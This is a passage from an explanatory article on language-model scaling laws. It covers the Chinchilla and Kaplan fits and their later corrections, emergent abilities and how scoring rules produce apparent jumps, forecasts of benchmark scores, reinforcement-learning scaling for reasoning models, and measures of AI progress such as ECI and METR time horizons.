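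Chinchilla beat Gopher using roughly the same compute. It scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large text collection. The models also differed in training algorithm and slightly in data mix, and they were the only comparable pair at that scale, but the gap is large and consistent.

The new advice to grow data as the square root of compute also removes most of the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found. Under that advice, the loss predicted by their data formula falls with an exponent of 0.0475 in compute, almost the same as the 0.050 in their compute formula. The point where the two predictions crossed therefore reflected the amount of data they had recommended more than the limits of text. Gopher and Chinchilla each used roughly two thirds of the compute at which the crossing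 was predicted.

### The floor

*E* is the loss of an ideal predictor. A floor of 1.69 means that even this predictor would, on average, be as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens.

This number is the value that makes the formula fit the bend in the results. Nobody has measured it. It applies only to the text and tokens that DeepMind used, so GPT-4's loss of 0.91 on OpenAI's code does not contradict it.

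An improvement looks larger when measured only above the floor. In the worked example, ten times the compute cut the total loss by 4% but cut the part above the floor by 29%. The floor also makes exponents from different papers hard to compare. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, note that Kaplan and colleagues reported a compute exponent of 0.057 for the whole loss in one version of their fit, while Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies 0.155 or more for the part above the floor. When Pearce and Song generated artificial results from that formula at the small scales Kaplan and colleagues used, and fitted them without a floor, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

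### Why the advice differed

The learning rate turned out to explain very little of the difference between the two groups' results, though it was a reasonable guess by Hoffmann and colleagues. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so their shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down.

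Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then changed one thing at a time, using over 900 training runs. The exponent here sets how fast the best model size grows with compute, and 0.5 is the Chinchilla answer:

| Cumulative change | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Original set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the final layer | 0.71 |
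| Shorten the warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in the learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the learning rate and other settings for each model size, without lowering the rate at the end | 0.50 |

(Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, which they reduced to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the amount of text per training step.)

All the changes that mattered affect small models most. The final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for each token, makes up a large share of a tiny model and almost none of a huge one. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for Porian and colleagues' larger models and by about 90% for their smallest. The long warm-up also affected small models most, since some of them should have finished training before it ended. These errors at small scales changed the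 slope of the fitted line, which made its recommendations increasingly wrong at larger scales.

Pearce and Song used mostly algebra to reach much the same conclusion about counting parameters. They also trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each and got an exponent of 0.49 or 0.74, depending only on which parameters they counted.

### An error in the Chinchilla formula

The Chinchilla paper had a problem too. Its formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, while its other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated without access to the original data. They recovered 240 usable results from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each dot, and fitted the formula again:

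$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The corrected fit agrees with 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. DeepMind's paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

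The correction looks minor until someone extrapolates. These predictions come from putting the same even split of compute into both formulas:

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss, original formula | Loss, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two formulas' predicted losses never differ by more than about 8%. But the original formula reaches a loss of 1.86 with ten times Chinchilla's compute, while the corrected one needs a thousand times. A scaling law that predicts the loss from a given amount of compute quite well can therefore still be very bad at predicting the compute needed to reach a given loss, which is what anyone who wants to date AGI from such a curve has to predict.

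The best balance of data and size is uncertain for a similar reason. If the two exponents are equal, the ideal number of tokens per parameter is (*B*/*A*)<sup>1/α</sup>, where *A* and *B* are the numerators of the size and data penalties and α is the shared exponent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives an example where α is 0.35 and *B* is 2.85 times *A*, so the ideal is the familiar 20. If *B* were 3.5 times *A*, the ideal would be 36. For runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

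Getting the balance between model size and training data somewhat wrong wastes little compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Developers often choose a smaller model and train it for longer than the formula recommends, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Even Gopher, which was far from the ideal, used only two to three and a half times the compute needed to reach its predicted loss, depending on which version of the formula is right. Chinchilla was an important efficiency gain, but by that measure it was not a breakthrough.

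### Why power laws?

Nobody has fully explained why prediction loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues called its relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious", and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason as unclear. Some theories explain power laws for other measures of error, but they are hard to extend to the loss that language models use.

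One family of theories treats every possible context as a point on a surface with *d* dimensions. A bigger network can divide the surface into smaller patches and treat each one separately, but in high dimensions, making all the patches even a little smaller takes a huge number of extra ones. The exponent is therefore proportional to 1/*d*. In a version by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan it is about 4/*d*, so an exponent of 0.076 would mean that language has roughly 53 dimensions that matter. The slope would then be a property of the data, which would explain why Hestness and colleagues couldn't change it by changing the network.

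Another theory, the quantization model of Eric Michaud and colleagues, treats knowledge as a long list of separate facts and skills, some needed constantly and most very rarely. Suppose the *k*th most useful item comes up with a frequency proportional to *k*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>, and a language model learns the most useful items first. Once it has learned *n* items, the loss from the rest is proportional to *n*<sup>−α</sup>, which is a power law. The total loss would fall smoothly even if the model learned each item suddenly. If the theory is right, a smooth loss curve is not evidence that individual abilities will arrive gradually.

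The quantization model predicts that if the exponent for size is α, the exponent for data is smaller, at α/(1+α). The original Chinchilla formula roughly agrees, with a data exponent of 0.28 against a predicted 0.25. But the corrected formula has a data exponent of 0.37 against a predicted 0.26, and Kaplan and colleagues also found a larger exponent for data than for size. These results count against the simplest form of the theory, though a more complicated version might still be correct.

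*Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that geometric theories explain the power law but not why loss levels off at a floor. Without a theory that explains both, researchers cannot tell from the formula alone where it will stop working.

### How well the laws have held

Researchers still find power laws when they look carefully, but this takes many training runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a power law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and only with 256 did it predict the larger model accurately. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 8% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28% at 134 million.

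This helps explain why other researchers have found many published laws hard to reproduce, especially those from models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues also found that six different ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's result, despite the apparent conflict, because a formula can predict the loss well and still lead to a poor division of compute. Lourie and colleagues warn that, even with thorough tuning, small errors compound in extrapolation, and they recommend using small models mainly to learn which designs scale better.

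A test at 268 million parameters is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gives better evidence, because a curve fitted to much smaller models trained by the same method accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. But the leading companies now disclose little about the size and training compute of their best models, so outsiders can't check the formulas on them. The loss graph that OpenAI published in 2026 uses calendar dates, so it can't be used to check whether a law fitted in 2022 still holds. Compute has a less stable relationship with test scores than with loss. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that the best scores available for a given amount of pretraining compute stayed nearly constant over time on four of six benchmarks, but kept rising in mathematics.

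## 2020–2026: from prediction loss to abilities

A company that can forecast its next model's loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do. Downstream tasks, such as adding numbers, answering exam questions or writing code, test this directly. Loss improves whenever the model gives the true token a slightly higher probability, but on most tasks an answer earns credit only if it is completely right. As models get larger, a task score can therefore stay at zero for several sizes and then rise steeply, even though loss falls smoothly.

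### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the smaller models' scores, because those scores were no better than guessing. Some of their examples:

| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
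|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Telling apart two senses of a word (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

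Their appendix lists 137 such abilities, by the count of a later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

These thresholds are rough. The two largest versions of GPT-3 differ 13-fold in compute, so an ability that appeared only in the largest could have emerged anywhere in between. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to do simple arithmetic. Wei and colleagues pointed out that better training data could make an ability appear with less compute.

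More scale was enough to beat guessing on Word in Context, a task that seemed in 2020 to need a new method. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single worked example. Brown and colleagues suspected the cause was its design, which reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat guessing with the left-to-right design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

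Some methods also work only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering, beat ordinary prompting only above about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Fine-tuning models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, though another group soon got it to work on smaller models of a different design. A team that tried either method only on small models might well have dropped it. This dependence on scale makes it difficult to count ideas separately.

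### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the tokens are independent, then

$$\text{exact-match accuracy} = p^{10} = e^{-10 \times \text{loss}},$$

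where the loss is the model's average loss on the tokens of the answer. In this invented example, the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times bigger:

| Relative size | Loss per token | Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
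| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

Accuracy per token rises steadily, and fastest among the small models. Exact-match accuracy barely changes over the first hundredfold increase in size, then rises sharply. The second model is about 3,000 times as likely as the first to get an answer completely right, but both would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions.

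Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict marking but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of those claims came from two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice mark that gives full credit or none. Finally, they produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

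This is strong evidence about arithmetic, although real tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. The jump in the last column of the table still matters to someone who needs working programs, because a program with one wrong token may not run. But the jump becomes easier to predict, because a forecaster can extend the smooth column and calculate the last one from it.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell even among models whose scores were flat. But they could not tell from the loss when the scores would start to rise. They also noted that many emergent tasks are multiple choice, so errors cannot build up over a long answer.

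### Why multiple-choice scores are harder

Some jumps in ability also appear when researchers measure performance on a continuous scale. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. All three measures improved only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du, Zeng and colleagues proposed defining an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have. Under this definition, researchers can use the loss curve to tell when an ability will appear, but only after someone has found the threshold.

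A follow-up by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explains much of the difficulty. A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give them 0.04 and 0.05. Its loss on the right option is lower, but it gets the question wrong.

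The team measured how well each question's score tracked training compute in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when the team rescaled the probabilities of the available options to add up to one. Plain accuracy weakened the correlations further. The Brier score, though smooth, didn't restore them, so a smooth measure can remove the appearance of a jump without making the result predictable.

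### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made before training finished. One accurately predicted GPT-4's loss using models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results.

The other forecast was of an ability. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

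$$-\text{average of } \ln(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha \times C^{-k},$$

where *C* is training compute and α and *k* are constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups, according to how difficult smaller models had found them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

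A thousandfold extrapolation of a coding score is impressive, and much longer than those in the academic studies below. But the logarithm of a zero solve rate is undefined, so the method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts. OpenAI could therefore forecast how an existing ability would improve, but not whether an absent one would appear. More attempts can reveal some hidden abilities, for the same reason that more test questions did in the arithmetic experiment.

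OpenAI also said that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI described no advance forecast for the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 around the top 10%.

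### Two steps or one

In the usual two-step forecast, researchers convert the loss that a scaling law predicts into a score, often with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *b* is the score from guessing, *a* is how far the score can rise above *b*, and *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss at the midpoint of the curve. The constant *k* sets the steepness and is negative, because scores rise as loss falls.

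Small errors in predicted loss can become large errors in predicted scores. At ten times Chinchilla's compute, the original and corrected Chinchilla formulas predict losses of 1.86 and 1.92, a difference of about 3%. On a hypothetical test with four options per question, a midpoint at a loss of 1.92 and a *k* of −10, those losses give scores of 73.4% and 62.5%, a difference of about 11 points.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss altogether. Working at Apple, they trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a direct formula to twelve benchmarks:

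$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

*Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and *A* and α are constants for each benchmark. The ten-token example above follows a formula of the same form, because its −ln *Q* is ten times the loss and the loss is a power law. That can't fully explain why a real benchmark, which mixes easy and hard questions, would follow the formula, and Krajewski and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

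They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. The direct method was off by an average of 2.0% of the true score, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. Errors on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 9.7% on school mathematics problems and 13.4% on one of the coding tests.

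This is good evidence that the extra step does harm when all the models share a recipe, but weaker evidence about very large models, because the biggest run used only about an eighth of GPT-3's compute. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded results less than five points above guessing when they fitted the formula, because these were too noisy, so their method has much the same limitation as OpenAI's.

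### How often the laws hold

Results on a dozen popular benchmarks may overstate how well loss predicts scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

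A task with a sudden but large improvement counts as a failure, so the 39% isn't the share of tasks on which bigger models do better. Some failures also reflect the range of models tested. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend, but another group's models, which covered a wider range of losses, showed one.

Details of the test also affected whether scores followed a scaling law. Lourie and colleagues (2025) compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks and showed three where the pattern differed. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a scaling law closely in the other's. The groups' tests differed in, among other things, the number of answer options. Forecasters therefore take a considerable risk when they apply a published law without checking it on their own models.

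In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) concluded that no single formula would fit so many different patterns, and trained a small neural network to make the forecasts instead. They trained it on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 training datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts the scores for the rest. It also receives the probabilities that the language model gave to 256,000 tokens, because an average hides how they vary. A model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 each has almost the same average loss as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.28, but the two models may be good at different things.

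The network's forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped formula, even though Hu and colleagues gave the formula the true later loss instead of making it forecast one. When they used each method to pick which of two runs would end with the better score on a task, the network was right 76.6% of the time and the formula 63.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

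About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the formula with a flexible network that took the earlier scores as input, and the rest came from the individual token probabilities. Adding average loss to the earlier scores gave no benefit, so a model's past scores are more useful than its average loss for this kind of forecast. But the network only forecasts up to five times the compute already used, within a run already under way, and all the tasks are multiple choice. A company can't use it to predict how a model a thousand times larger will perform.

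### When the data or the post-training changes

The link between loss and ability is much stronger when the training data stays the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size, design, training settings and how they split text into tokens. Lourie and colleagues also checked this with two versions of the transformer that differ in where they rescale the network's internal values. On several simple tests, both versions fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss.

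The models in this comparison had at most 134 million parameters, and the tests had to be ones on which such small models score above chance, so the result can't rule out differences on harder tasks. As a practical rule, developers can still expect a new design that reaches a given loss with less compute on the same data to reach the matching abilities with less compute too, even if nobody knows in advance what those abilities will be.

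Changing the data breaks this rule. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of web text, instead of their usual mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. These models scored no better than chance on coding and mathematics, even though they had the same design and a similar range of compute. On eight more general tasks the direct formula still fitted well, but with new constants, so the forecasts for particular abilities did not carry over from one dataset to the other.

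The relationship between loss and ability also depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection of text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the two groups followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to score much higher at the same loss, because a model can predict code poorly and still do well on common-sense questions. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better.

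Post-training also changes the link between prediction loss and abilities, more for some abilities than for others. In 2023 OpenAI found that, on average, GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger set of models from 2022 to 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that mostly tests knowledge, models that had only been pretrained scored close to the best post-trained models with the same pretraining compute, but they were far behind in mathematics and in following instructions.

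Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing sets of results and evaluated over 2,000 more models. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models would beat. At 10<sup>24</sup> operations, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. To see whether this boundary moved over time, they fitted it to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On the four benchmarks where it hardly moved, the share of newer models below it stayed within two points of the expected 98%. Most of these periods were only three months long, but the boundaries also held for most later models, except in mathematics.

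The difference between knowledge and mathematics is clearest among models of the same size. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the earliest and latest dates in their data, the best score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5. Some of both increases probably came from training later models on more text, which uses more compute without making them larger. Familiarity with the questions could also have helped, although a separate check on 90 models found no clear sign of this on a 2025 mathematics contest.

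Post-training made a large difference in mathematics, so a forecaster who relied on pretraining loss alone would have badly underestimated how well the later models did.

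## 2023–2026: reasoning models and the change in the pace of progress

Doubts about pretraining became public in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and an early believer in scale, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. When OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, o1 already outperformed it.

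### Was text running out?

Sutskever offered an explanation in a talk that December, saying that computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had estimated earlier in 2024 that the stock of usable public text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens.

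The limit on training data is real, but it's a poor explanation for a slowdown in 2024. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train. By McCandlish's figure, that is at least 270 times the compute used to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Developers who train small models for longer than the Chinchilla formula recommends will run out of data sooner, but not by enough to close that gap.

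Extra text was also becoming less valuable. In the two versions of the Chinchilla formula, increasing the training data from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only 0.02 to 0.05. This extrapolates well beyond the data used to fit the formula, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

A simpler explanation is that companies had mostly stopped scaling up. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) points out that, apart from xAI with Grok 3, no company seemed to be serving a model trained with much more compute than GPT-4. *gw's Shortform* (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before March 2026. That is a commentator's claim, but if it's right, the plateau is weak evidence against the scaling laws, because the most prominent company had hardly increased the scale of its pretraining.

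### How a reasoning model learns

Reinforcement learning needs far less human writing than pretraining does. It needs problems whose answers a program can check, and it can use the same problems repeatedly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used about 53,000 mathematics problems in their main experiments at Meta. Their set-up is typical:

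1. The model receives 48 problems and writes 16 separate attempts at each. An attempt can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. If the reasoning runs too long, the program inserts a phrase that makes the model stop and answer.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the average reward for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25.
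4. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. It limits how much any one batch can change the model.
5. The updated model attempts the next batch.

Nobody has to grade the individual steps of the reasoning. If attempts in which the model checks its work are right more often, training makes checking more common. A long chain of thought also uses the loop from output back to input many times.

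The method depends heavily on what the model could already do. If all 16 attempts are wrong, each one scores zero after the subtraction and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but the chance falls to 1.6% if it succeeds once in a thousand tries. Pretraining therefore has to produce a model that sometimes succeeds before this kind of training can make it succeed reliably.

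### o1, o3 and two new curves

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, that December. The scores below are Epoch AI's, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and OpenAI's, on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American secondary-school students:

| Model | Full release | ECI | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | 12% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 74% |
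| GPT-4.5 (no reasoning training) | February 2025 | 137.2 | 37% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 92% |

OpenAI published two charts with o1, one showing its AIME accuracy rising with the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other showing it rising with the compute spent on thinking before each answer. In both, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain required multiplying compute by about the same factor. OpenAI left the amounts of compute off both charts.

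Improving results through more reasoning could require far more compute. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test how well systems learn new rules, an early version of o3 scored 76%. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 88%.

Companies used little compute for reinforcement learning at first. According to Khatri and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

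### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a scaling law for reinforcement learning. They measured the share of attempts that were right on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 25%, has a ceiling of 61% and reaches the midpoint after 5,000 GPU-hours, with *B* equal to 1. The ceiling is from their best recipe, and the other numbers are invented. The model's pass rate is 43% after 5,000 GPU-hours. Increasing compute tenfold, to 50,000 GPU-hours, raises it by 15 points to 58%, and another tenfold increase raises it by about 3 points to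 60.6%.

Most of the design choices tested changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. The largest effect came from calculating the final layer at higher numerical precision, which raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. This fix is probably an efficiency gain, because the ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. A larger model had a higher ceiling, so the old recipe could probably have reached 61% on a somewhat bigger model. The fix counts as a breakthrough only if the model is held fixed, since no amount of extra training under the old recipe would have brought that model to 61%.

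The fitted curves also predicted longer runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. This is a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's for GPT-4. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that few training runs get far enough to show a ceiling, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve that levels off. In mathematics, both were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. A company can use them to decide whether to continue a run, but they're little help in predicting a model two generations away.

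### Toby Ord's objection

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that these gains take much more compute than they seem to. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he points out that pretraining gives the model feedback on every token, whereas a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt. In Khatri and colleagues' set-up, the model may have to generate over 14,000 tokens to get that bit.

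Ord also thinks that most of the improvement comes from teaching models to use longer chains of thought. Answers of a fixed length improve too, but too little to drive progress. On his reading of the o1 charts, 100 times as much thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer thinking every time someone asks a question.

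R1-Zero's numbers support at least part of this. If reinforcement learning takes 3.75% of the compute that pretraining takes, a tenfold increase brings it to 37.5%, and another brings it to nearly four times the compute of pretraining. A company can sustain that growth for only a couple of generations before it needs a much larger total budget. That's a good reason to expect a slowdown eventually, though the gains so far are real.

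### The pace changes

Two measures have covered enough models to show a change in pace. The ECI assumes that each model has a single level of capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimated all of these together from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. In its simplest form, the model is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(c - d)}},$$

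where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link the tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI found that growth in the best score accelerated by 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It put the change in April 2024, five months before OpenAI previewed o1. The date may be this early because the fitted line has one bend and no jumps, so it has to steepen before a sudden gain in order to match it. Another possible reason is that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 132.3 in May 2024, five points more than GPT-4 Turbo had a month earlier. The margins of error on both scores are larger than that gap, so the exact month is unreliable.

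In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But nobody had the index in 2024 to detect this change as it happened.

The other measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then have a model attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they fit a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. With *t* for human time and *h* for the model's time horizon, it can be written as

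$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

A model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time at 25 minutes. Those two figures imply that β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, is about 0.8. At that value, GPT-5 would still finish about a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours. A time horizon therefore doesn't measure how long anyone can leave the model to work unsupervised.

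In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling every seven months since 2019, or growing 3.3-fold a year. The data since 2024 give a doubling time of about three and a half to four months, or 8- to 11-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated a smaller acceleration, of 40% from October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

The change in pace looked smaller at the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, down from a historical 210. He had thought a big increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 fell far short of that, and he saw no very large jumps.

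### Why long horizons are hard to measure

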